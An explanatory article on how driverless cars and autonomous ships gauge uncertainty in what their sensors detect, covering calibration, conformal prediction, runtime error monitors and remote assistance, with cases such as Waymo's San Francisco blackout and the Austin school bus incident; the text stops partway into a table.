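# How autonomous vehicles and vessels judge their own perception and ask people for help

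## What do these machines do when they are unsure what they see?

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do the work of a human driver. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Engineers are also building automated trucks and ships. These machines depend on a perception system, meaning the sensors and the software that turn raw measurements into a list of objects, free space and signals. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their return. The list is an estimate that can include things that are not there or miss real ones, and the software often produces some indication that part of it is doubtful.

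SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for road vehicles. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The term ADS applies to Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, and it works only under stated conditions. A Level 5 system does not have those restrictions. A driverless taxi confined to one part of a city is a Level 4 vehicle. Uncertainty about what it detects is harder to resolve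 than in a Level 3 car because nobody aboard is responsible for resolving it.

The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, times of day, speeds and other circumstances in which the maker designed the system to work. The maker sets these limits and can change them. In one of SAE's examples, the vehicle is limited to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

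### A shape in the lane

A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when its camera picks up a dark shape in the lane about 60 metres ahead. The software that searches the image for objects lists the shape as a detection, with a class ("debris"), a position and a confidence score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lidar has only a handful of points from the same place, too few to outline anything. If the scores are well calibrated, about 35 in 100 such detections are right, but engineers have to check the calibration separately.

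Several things could produce this pair of readings. An empty plastic bag sends back few laser pulses because it is thin, and a strip of torn truck tyre may send back few because it is low and dark. A patch of fresh tar can look like an object to the camera, while the lidar detects only road surface. The car can safely drive over the bag and the tar, but perhaps not over the tyre.

Suppose the software discards every detection that scores below 0.5. The car then ignores the tar, but if the shape is a tyre, the system has a missed object, meaning a real object that it fails to report. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 keeps the tyre but also the tar, so the car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. This is a false alarm, and it is dangerous because the driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard on an empty road. For a given detector, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases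 the other. Real systems lessen this problem by comparing successive images and several sensors, but here the sensors disagree, and the car is covering almost 14 metres every second.

### Five responses

The car may continue driving. This is defensible when another source of information makes up for the doubtful one. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway system that is designed to operate only where lane lines are visible. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map, its other sensors and the path of the vehicle ahead. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over because it has gone too long without them.

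A car that detects a possible tyre 60 metres ahead can slow down to gain more time to look. If it continues at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it has about 2.6 seconds before it must start to brake. This assumes that it can brake firmly, at a deceleration *a* of 4 metres per second squared, and ignores delays in the software and the brakes. The distance it needs to stop from a speed *v* is *v*²/(2*a*), or about 24 metres here, which leaves 36 metres to travel before braking.

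If the vehicle slows at once to 30 km/h, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres to reach that speed. It then needs less than 9 metres to stop, which leaves another 20 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before it must brake. This doubles the time it has to look, from 2.6 seconds to 5.2. The data also improve, because laser pulses land closer together on a nearer object, and a tyre's outline starts to appear.

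Five seconds is still very little time for a person in another city to open a video feed, understand a question and answer it, so a car that asks for help will usually have to stop or nearly stop first. In SAE's example, a driverless car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

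When a driverless vehicle's automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere can give it information or advice so that the trip can continue. SAE International calls this remote assistance. The system still performs the entire driving task throughout. At Waymo, the car initiates each request, and its software may use the advice or reject it.

In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. J3016 does not separately define remote monitoring, in which someone watches a vehicle without waiting for a request, and other bodies classify it differently. ISO (2025), in a standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, includes it in "remote support", along with giving information and temporary driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, classifies a person who watches the road in order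 to make immediate, safety-critical interventions as a remote driver. The British classification is more useful for judging a company's claims, because someone who must step in within a second or two is doing a driver's job whatever their title. Waymo says its assistants do not monitor its cars continuously.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system seeks a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault and the place, the car may stop in its own lane, pull over to the shoulder, or in some cases drive itself back to a depot. The word "minimal" can understate the risk to a car stopped in a live traffic lane. At the United Nations, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".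 The new UN regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, UN News (2026) reported in June.

Vehicles often stop and ask for help at the same time. The best practice for remote assistance from the industry group AVSC (2023) describes systems that bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed what their designers allowed for, and it lists the same circumstances as triggers for a request for help. Such a stop is not always clearly distinct from a pause in ordinary driving. A car that waits in front of a bag for an answer can still continue its trip, but may have to end it if no answer comes.

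The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), a non-mandatory code from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, uses a parallel set of terms for ships. Each automated system on board has its own operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". A ship that cannot stay inside its envelope enters a predefined "fallback state", which the code does not define as a stop. Remote operators work in a remote operations centre, usually ashore, and the code's term "remote operation" covers anything from a single function to the whole ship.

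The remaining response is for people at the company to withdraw the service, for many vehicles at once, from the conditions that cause the trouble. In December 2025 a power failure put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation before the car crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

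Other Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. Waymo then directed its whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to a company statement that Smart Cities Dive (2025) quoted. Service resumed on Sunday evening.

Within a day the fleet had gone from continuing, to asking for help, to stopping, to being withdrawn. Developers generally program such vehicles to stop when they are unsure, according to another Fortune article (2025). That is usually a sound rule for one car on a quiet street, but in San Francisco many cars stopped at the same time, at the junctions where the remaining traffic most needed room. Waymo later announced a software update to take its cars through dark intersections "more decisively". In effect, cars with this kind of doubt would continue instead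 of asking for help.

### Sensor, interpretation, action

"Unsure" covers three problems. The sensor may not be working properly, the software may misread data from a working sensor, or the system may read the data correctly but still be unable to determine what it should do. Each problem has a different remedy, so a design that confuses them will often apply the wrong one.

The thin lidar return in the opening case could come from a thin object or from mud on the lidar's window. If the cause is mud, slowing down will not help, because the next hundred measurements will be as poor as the last. A remote person who receives only that lidar's data cannot judge any better. The car needs a way to check the lidar itself, and SAE International assigns that kind of work to the ADS, which monitors its own performance from Level 3 upwards. In one of SAE's examples, a radar failure prevents a Level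 3 system from reliably detecting objects in its path. The system immediately asks the person to take over and slows down during the several seconds they need to resume driving.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, describes how an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children in clear weather and daylight, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus while it stood there.

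The investigators have not yet determined a cause, and nothing in their preliminary account suggests a faulty sensor. On the facts so far, the car was right to be cautious at first, and the person who answered its request for help was wrong. When a car asks for help, it replaces its own uncertain reading of the scene with a person's, which is also uncertain and can be worse.

At the dark traffic lights in San Francisco, the difficulty was deciding what to do. A car that asks for help at an unlit signal may have identified the signal correctly and may know the rule for it, but still be unsure whether it is safe to go while other drivers may not be taking turns. SAE International gives a clearer example, in which a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks. The car detects them and reports that it cannot get past. A remote assistant then provides a new path around them, which the car drives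 by itself. The car needed a person's judgement about where it may go, which sharper cameras would not have provided.

The three problems can also hide one another. A dirty camera lens lowers the confidence scores of everything the camera detects, so a sensor fault first appears as uncertainty about interpretation. A confidence score covers only the interpretation, so a score of 0.99 for "traffic signal, unlit" doesn't settle who should cross first. A missed object has no score at all. If the camera software had found nothing in the lane and the few lidar points had looked like noise, the car would have continued towards the tyre at 50 km/h, because there would have been no recorded uncertainty to trigger any of the other four responses.

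## How does a system estimate whether a detection is right?

The confidence score of 0.35 on the dark shape in the lane comes from a neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from labelled example images. For each candidate box, the network combines many weighted measurements of the image into one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a fixed function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Many detectors use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is the logit. It turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, 2.2 into 0.9 and −0.62 into 0.35. Other networks use softmax, which makes the scores for all the classes add up to 1.

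The score has the same range as a probability, but neither function measures how often the detector is right. Training also tends to push scores too high. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty that grows as the correct class's score falls. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores. The network will still make mistakes on new images, many of them with high scores.

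### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the share of detections that prove correct. Engineers measure any mismatch on labelled images that they did not use for training. They sort the detections into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its detections that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

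ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of detections in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of detections, accₘ is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the mean score of all detections in the bin.

Suppose a detector produces 100 detections with a mean score of 0.9, of which 75 are correct, and another 100 with a mean score of 0.6, of which 55 are correct. The gaps between mean score and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each of these two bins holds half of the detections, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The detector is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 in the higher-scoring bin, whose detections a planner would be most likely to act on.

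A detector can have a low ECE and still give uninformative scores. In the same example, 130 of the 200 detections are correct, so a detector that gave every one of them a score of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help tell a tyre from a patch of tar. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also used measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It penalises uninformative scores as well as miscalibrated ones.

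Measuring a detector's calibration requires a rule for when a box counts as correct, which programs that label whole images do not need. One common rule requires a minimum overlap with the true box, while another accepts a box whose centre lies within 2 metres of the real object's centre. A detector can be well calibrated under one rule and badly calibrated under the other. Average calibration can also hide differences within the image. Detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). This matters for driving because a pedestrian about to step into the road is often near an edge.

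### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest widely used correction. Engineers divide every logit by one number *T*, the temperature, before they apply the sigmoid or softmax. They choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training, and they leave the network unchanged. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

For the detector above, suppose that all the detections in each group have the same score. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.197. With *T* = 2, the logit becomes 1.099 and the score becomes 0.75, which is exactly the share of that group's detections that were correct. A score of 0.6 has a logit of 0.405, which becomes 0.203, giving a new score of 0.55. The same value of *T* corrects both groups, and the ECE falls almost to zero. Real corrections are rarely this exact, but Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling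 worked surprisingly well. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Correcting all detections with a single temperature leaves the order of their scores unchanged. If the tar scored higher than the tyre before, it still does afterwards, so the detector gets no better at separating real objects from false ones. The correction only makes the scores more accurate estimates of how likely each detection is to be right.

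It also relies on new images resembling those used to choose *T*. Suppose that in fog only 60 of 100 detections with a raw score of 0.9 are correct. The system still divides by 2 and reports 0.75, because *T* is a constant and does not adjust for fog. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low when the distortion was slight but grew considerably as it became stronger.

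The same thing happens with current driving detectors. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled city driving. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest. They then repeated the test on versions of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The figures below are calibration errors, averaged over object classes and several score cut-offs. Temperature scaling here uses a separate temperature for each class.

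| Detector and data | No correction | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, normal data | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Camera, corrupted data | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| Lidar, normal data | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Lidar, corrupted data | 22.5% | 13.4% |

Temperature scaling still reduced the calibration error on the corrupted data, but the remaining error was nearly twice as large as on normal data. An engineer who had measured an error of 5.3% on normal data before deployment could not have detected the increase from the confidence scores alone.

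Beemelmanns and colleagues propose making the correction depend on how familiar each detection is. Their method records the network's internal descriptions of the objects it detected correctly in training. When a new detection's description lies far from these, the method adjusts the score more cautiously. With corrupted camera data, its error was only slightly lower than that of the best conventional correction, at 7.2% compared with 7.4%. The gain was larger when they trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Familiarity seems to be a useful signal, but on this evidence it does not make calibration reliable in bad conditions.

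### Noise and lack of knowledge

A score can be low because the data is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). When an object is distant, blurred or half hidden, the image doesn't have enough detail to show where its edges are, and a better network would have the same difficulty with the same image. If the training images contained very few torn tyres, the network may not recognise one reliably even in a sharp image, and training on more examples would help.

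A system may be unsure about a dark shape in the lane because of both noise in the image and gaps in its training. Driving closer reduces the noise but helps much less with the gaps in training, because the same network interprets the closer images. A single confidence score does not distinguish between these two causes.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty matters more while a vehicle is driving. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) prefer aleatoric uncertainty because, even in a well-trained network, it varies with the difficulty of each image, which depends on distance, obstruction and image quality. They argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the model and its data improve. Their argument is good for ordinary traffic but weaker for rare objects, because a developer may never have enough examples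 of them. Confident mistakes about rare objects are also the most likely to go unnoticed.

### Ensembles, dropout and predicted spreads

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing several networks. Engineers train, for example, five copies of the same detector on the same data, but start each with different random weights and show it the images in a different order. All five process every camera frame. Software groups overlapping boxes of the same class and averages each group to produce the final detection. The differences between the boxes in a group measure uncertainty about the object's position, and the number of networks that found the object helps indicate whether the detection is right. The networks usually agree where training data were plentiful but may disagree where they were scarce.

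An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, memory and computation of one. The networks can run in parallel, so the delay need not be five times as long, but the car must carry and power the extra hardware. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Ensembles were also the best calibrated of the methods they compared when the inputs were strongly distorted.

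Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. In the Monte Carlo version, they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different part of the network. As with an ensemble, software then combines the boxes and measures how much they vary. There is only one network to train and store, but six runs take about six times the computation of one. If dropout affects only the final layers, the system can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest.

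Neither ensembles nor dropout improved calibration in Beemelmanns and colleagues' driving tests. The camera detector's calibration error was 8.6% with one ordinary, uncorrected network, 9.1% with an ensemble of six networks, and 9.5% with six dropout runs. The ensemble also lowered mean average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, from 38 to 33 out of 100, probably because the grouping step merged traffic cones and barriers that stood close together. Ovadia's image classifiers did not need this step because they gave one label per image, so the earlier success of ensembles may not carry over to detectors in crowded streets.

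A cheaper approach is to have the network predict its own margin of error. Besides a position for each edge of the box, the network outputs a standard deviation σ, the typical size of the error it should expect there. During training, the penalty for an edge is

(error)²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term adds a large penalty when the error is large and σ is small, and the second adds a penalty that grows with σ. For an error of 10 pixels, the total penalty is 13.2 if σ is 2, 2.8 if σ is 10, and 3.9 if σ is 50. It is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Over many examples, the network learns to output a larger σ for the kinds of images in which its errors are usually larger, such as those of distant or partly hidden objects.

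This method needs one run per frame and only a few extra outputs, though engineers must train the network with the new penalty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty. An unfamiliar object can still get a small σ because the network did not learn in training how large an error to expect for such objects.

In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, the predicted spreads worked much better than ensembles for the position of an object's centre. The tests measured how often the true position fell inside intervals meant to contain it a given share of the time, such as 80%. With the camera detector, the actual share differed from the intended share by an average of 4.4 percentage points for the predicted spreads and 28.9 points for the ensemble. Temperature scaling for each class reduced the 4.4-point difference to 1.7 points, but it rose to 3.8 points on the corrupted data.

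### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a margin with a mathematical guarantee, whatever network made the prediction. In the split version, engineers hold back a set of labelled examples that they did not use for training. The procedure for one edge of a box has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the *n* held-back examples and record the size of its error in each, in pixels.
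2. Choose the share of failures to accept, called α.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. Add that distance as a margin on either side of every new predicted edge.

With 99 examples and a 10% error target, the bound is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 12 pixels, the system adds a 12-pixel margin on both sides of every new edge.

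If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve. A poor detector gets wider margins than a good one, but both detectors' margins contain the true edge at least 90% of the time on average.

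The 90% coverage guarantee requires the new data to resemble the calibration data. The exact requirement, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their statistics. Successive frames from a snowy road do not meet this requirement if the calibration examples came mostly from dry roads. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 examples, the true coverage from one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

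The method also does not guarantee 90% coverage in each kind of scene. Suppose that 80% of the examples show daylight and 20% show night. If the margin contains the true edge 95% of the time by day and 70% at night, its average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. This meets the guarantee, even though the margin misses the true edge in 30% of the night examples.

Ries and colleagues applied the method to three collections of driving images: KITTI, BDD and CODA, which focuses on unusual objects. They allowed a 10% error rate for each edge of a box. Because the errors on the four edges might all fall on different boxes, the method guarantees that at least 100% − 4 × 10% = 60% of boxes have every edge within its margin. The measured share was 69% to 75%. A developer who wants to guarantee 90% would have to allow only 2.5% per edge and accept wider margins.

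They also compared fixed margins with margins that grow and shrink with the network's predicted spread. The variable margins raised the overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80% on KITTI and from 45% to 51% on CODA. Coverage of the whole box fell slightly, from 75% to 72% on KITTI and from 72% to 70% on CODA, but stayed well above the guaranteed 60%. This is a reasonable trade-off for a planner, because unnecessarily wide boxes make free road space unavailable.

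The CODA result offers only limited reassurance about new conditions. The detector was trained on BDD images, so CODA was unfamiliar to it, but the calibration examples apparently came from CODA, so the margins were already adjusted to the new data. A car that drives into unfamiliar conditions has no labelled examples of them to calibrate with.

Where conditions are known in advance, engineers can calibrate separately for each one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) did this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* with conformal risk control, a related method that sets the detector's score cut-off instead of a margin. It chooses the highest cut-off that keeps the average share of missed objects below a chosen limit, which was 20% in their tests. When they set the cut-off using clear daytime images from BDD100K, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate cut-offs for night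 conditions brought the share of missed objects back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

No car could drive with that many false alarms. The detector had learned from general photographs rather than driving scenes, so one trained for the road would probably produce fewer. But the guarantee limits only one kind of error and allows the other to grow as large as necessary. The method also requires the car to identify the conditions it is in, and the software that Taylor and colleagues tried for recognising weather from camera images could not reliably detect fog.

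### Evidence from successive frames

Tracking software lets a vehicle judge an object from several images rather than one. It links detections in successive frames and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each object exists. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the object exists divided by the probability that it does not.

Suppose that 0.35 is a calibrated probability for the dark shape, so the odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Suppose also that the detector finds a real object of this kind in 80% of frames and produces a false detection at a given place in 20%. Each new detection then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one more detection the odds are 2.15, a probability of 68%, and after another they are 8.6, or 90%. If the next frame shows nothing, the tracker multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the probability returns to 68%. A good tracker also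 accounts for whether the object was visible, because a missing detection is very weak evidence that the object is absent if a lorry is blocking the view.

This calculation treats every frame as independent evidence, which is often wrong. A patch of tar that looks like debris in one frame will probably look like debris in the next, because neither the tar nor the network has changed. After five more detections, the formula gives a probability of 99.8%, even if all five repeat the same mistake.

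The error also makes other sensors less useful. Suppose the car is now close enough for its lidar to outline a real tyre 90% of the time, whereas tar would produce such an outline only 5% of the time. If the lidar detects nothing above the road surface, the odds that the object is a tyre should be multiplied by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. The probability falls only from 99.8% to 98% if the tracker has counted the five camera detections as independent, but it falls to 18% if the tracker has counted them as one piece of evidence. An extra sensor with different weaknesses can add more information than many more frames from the same camera.

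The predicted spreads matter in tracking too, because trackers normally give more weight to a measurement with a smaller spread. If the camera places an object at 60 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres, and the lidar places it at 57 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the usual weighted average is 57.1 metres. If the camera network wrongly reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average becomes 59.4 metres, which is more than 2 metres further away.

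### From uncertainty to a driving decision

The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, can use this information only if it receives more than a list of boxes. The simplest approach is to discard detections whose probability is below a cut-off that reflects how bad each kind of error is. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. If a missed object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is λ*p* from discarding a detection with probability *p* and 1 − *p* from keeping it. Keeping it is better when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and the system discards the shape, which has a probability of 0.35. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1 and the system keeps the shape. The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, which is the main practical reason for correcting the scores.

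A planner can also adjust the strength of its response, as in an early system described in *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022). SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is the branch of vehicle safety that deals with hazards caused by a system's limited abilities rather than by a fault. In the paper's example, a street cleaner wears a striped uniform that resembles a traffic cone. When he bends or squats with his back to the car, the detector may label him as a cone. The planner would then pass close by, as it would with an object that cannot move.

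The system runs an ensemble of detectors and averages their scores for each class. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how undecided the averaged scores are, by adding up

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

over all the classes. Each class contributes nothing when its score *p* is 0 or 1, and contributes most, 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. If three of five networks give 0.9 to "person" and 0.1 to "cone", and the other two do the reverse, the averages are 0.58 and 0.42. The entropy is 1.36, close to the two-class maximum of 1.39, even though each network on its own was confident. The system increases the entropy further if some of the networks did not find the object at all.

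Two thresholds then divide the result into low, medium and high uncertainty. The planner surrounds each object with a zone that the car tries to avoid. An object labelled as a cone gets a cone's zone when uncertainty is low, a person's zone when it is medium, and a person's zone plus a further margin when it is high. The car can therefore give a doubtful cone more room without having to decide what the object is. Peng and colleagues recommend that the car limit its functions or pull over if the overall risk is too high. When to ask a person for help is a separate decision.

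In a staged video of 538 frames, the system's warnings were correct 97.7% of the time. On a more varied set of over 1,000 difficult images with about 4,000 objects, it identified risky detections with 90% accuracy and a 10.8% false alarm rate. These results are encouraging for a demonstration, but one staged scene and a set of selected images cannot establish how often the warnings would be right in ordinary traffic.

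The entropy also combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Five networks that all gave 0.58 to "person" and 0.42 to "cone" would produce the same 1.36 as the five that disagreed, although agreement on those scores suggests a poor image and disagreement suggests a gap in training. If all five networks learned the same mistake from the same data, they would all label the worker a cone with high confidence, so the entropy would be low and the zone would stay small.

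The system can widen its margin only around an object that at least one of the five networks has found. Conformal margins have the same restriction because they enlarge existing boxes. Lowering the score cut-off recovers some objects, but Taylor and colleagues note that others have no matching box at any cut-off, so some limits on missed objects are impossible to meet. Because a missed object has no box to score, researchers such as Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, train separate monitors to recognise frames in which the detector has probably missed something.

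## How can a system notice what it has missed?

A runtime monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the perception system and checks for indirect signs that a detector has missed something. It raises an alarm when the perception system is probably wrong.

Both missed objects and false ones are worth detecting. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, the researchers altered the perception system's output before it reached the software that controls the car. Removing real objects and adding nonexistent ones each significantly raised the odds of a collision, so a car cannot treat every alarm as an obstacle.

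### Activations inside the detector

The first part of a detector's network, the backbone, processes an image in stages and turns it into a stack of grids of numbers called activations. Each grid has high activations where a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early stage or something like a wheel in a late one. The rest of the network converts the activations into boxes and scores. A half-hidden car may produce activations that are too weak to yield a box but still differ from those of an empty road. Activations also reflect the type of scene, and detectors miss more objects in some types than in others.

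To train a monitor on activations, engineers freeze the detector, run it on labelled images from outside its training set, and compare its boxes with the true ones. Keser and Knoll mark a frame as an error if at least one real object has no matching box. A matching box must have the right class, and its overlap with the true box must be at least half of the area the two cover together. The monitor, a small second network, then learns to predict this mark from the detector's activations alone. On the road, it scores each frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

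Earlier monitors of this type generally used only the last stage of the backbone. Keser and Knoll's method, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), uses all four stages. It averages each grid into one number, which leaves 256 to 2,048 numbers per stage, and learns how much weight to give each stage. The monitor has 1.8 million adjustable parameters, about a sixth as many as the last-stage monitors, and adds less than a millisecond per frame.

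Keser and Knoll tested LFA with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on two collections of driving images, KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled images, and BDD100K, which is larger and more varied. The task was to detect vehicles and people. They compared LFA with three other monitors. One used only the detector's confidence scores. The other two used activations from the last backbone stage, one with all of them unchanged and the other with the less informative ones suppressed.

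The table gives two results for each monitor. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with an error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The percentage is the share of frames with an error for which the monitor raised no alarm at the chosen threshold.

| Monitor | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
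|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.854; 18% | 0.735; 31% | 0.798; 42% | 0.701; 17% |
| Last stage | 0.891; 6% | 0.793; 20% | 0.774; 33% | 0.697; 4% |
| Last stage, some activations suppressed | 0.887; 6% | 0.772; 46% | 0.770; 39% | 0.699; 7% |
| LFA | 0.912; 21% | 0.842; 20% | 0.805; 13% | 0.716; 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in all four tests. But with DETR on KITTI, it failed to flag 21% of the error frames, while the last-stage monitors failed to flag only 6%. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it summarises performance over all possible thresholds and a car has to use one.

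Keser and Knoll attribute this result to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which they say left few error frames, but their other figures suggest that error frames were common. They also report F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. If F1 refers to the error frames, as it normally would, about 96% of the plain last-stage monitor's alarms were right. With an AUROC of 0.89, that is possible only if more than half of the test frames contained a missed object. The same calculation for BDD100K with Faster R-CNN shows that almost a third of LFA's alarms were false when it achieved its 3%.

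With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, LFA raised AUROC to 0.842, from 0.793 for a plain monitor that used only the last stage. Weighting all the stages equally gave 0.820, so about half of the gain came from using several stages and about half from learning their weights. The learned weights differed between the two datasets. The second stage received half of the weight on KITTI, and the third received two-thirds on BDD100K. A developer who moves a monitor to new cities or cameras should probably expect to retrain it.

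An LFA alarm applies to the whole frame and doesn't show where the missed object is. In training, a parked van far down a side street counts as much as a cyclist directly ahead. The monitor also depends on how people labelled the images. In one frame, LFA raised an alarm although the detector had correctly found some distant vehicles that the labellers had left out.

### Unfamiliar input

Engineers can build a detector of unfamiliar input without examples of failure. They fit a statistical model, often a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, to the internal descriptions that a network produces for its training images. A new image with description *x* gets a novelty score of −ln *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the model's density at *x*. The score is low near the centre of a large cluster, and each thousandfold drop in density raises it by 6.9.

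Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary road scenes, it usually rebuilds them well and unfamiliar objects badly. The difference between the original and the copy shows where the unfamiliar object is.

The novelty of an input is an imperfect predictor of perception errors. A system may draw a correct bounding box around a lorry painted like a whale, even if the training data contained nothing like it, and may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary street at night. Engineers therefore have to measure how well novelty predicts errors in each task.

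*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether novelty scores can predict failures in two research programs. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras, and the scores predicted its badly drawn lanes with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. VAD plans a path from camera images, and the scores predicted its planning failures with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, little or no better than guessing.

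*Learn from Experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used familiarity with particular places, predicting a detector's performance at each one from its record there on previous drives. One version of the model gave more weight to drives when the place had looked similar. On 60 km of urban driving data, both versions led to fewer wrong decisions about where the vehicle should drive itself. The method suits a taxi that covers the same streets every day, because a junction that causes trouble one evening may well do so the next, but it helps less with roadworks that appeared overnight.

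### Easier correlates of failure

A monitor can get a high AUROC by recognising something that merely tends to accompany failure. Advani and colleagues examined this by training some monitors on a network's internal activations, some on information available outside the network, and some on both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the lanes it had drawn. For VAD, it was the car's own motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for each monitor.

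| What counts as a failure | Activations | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
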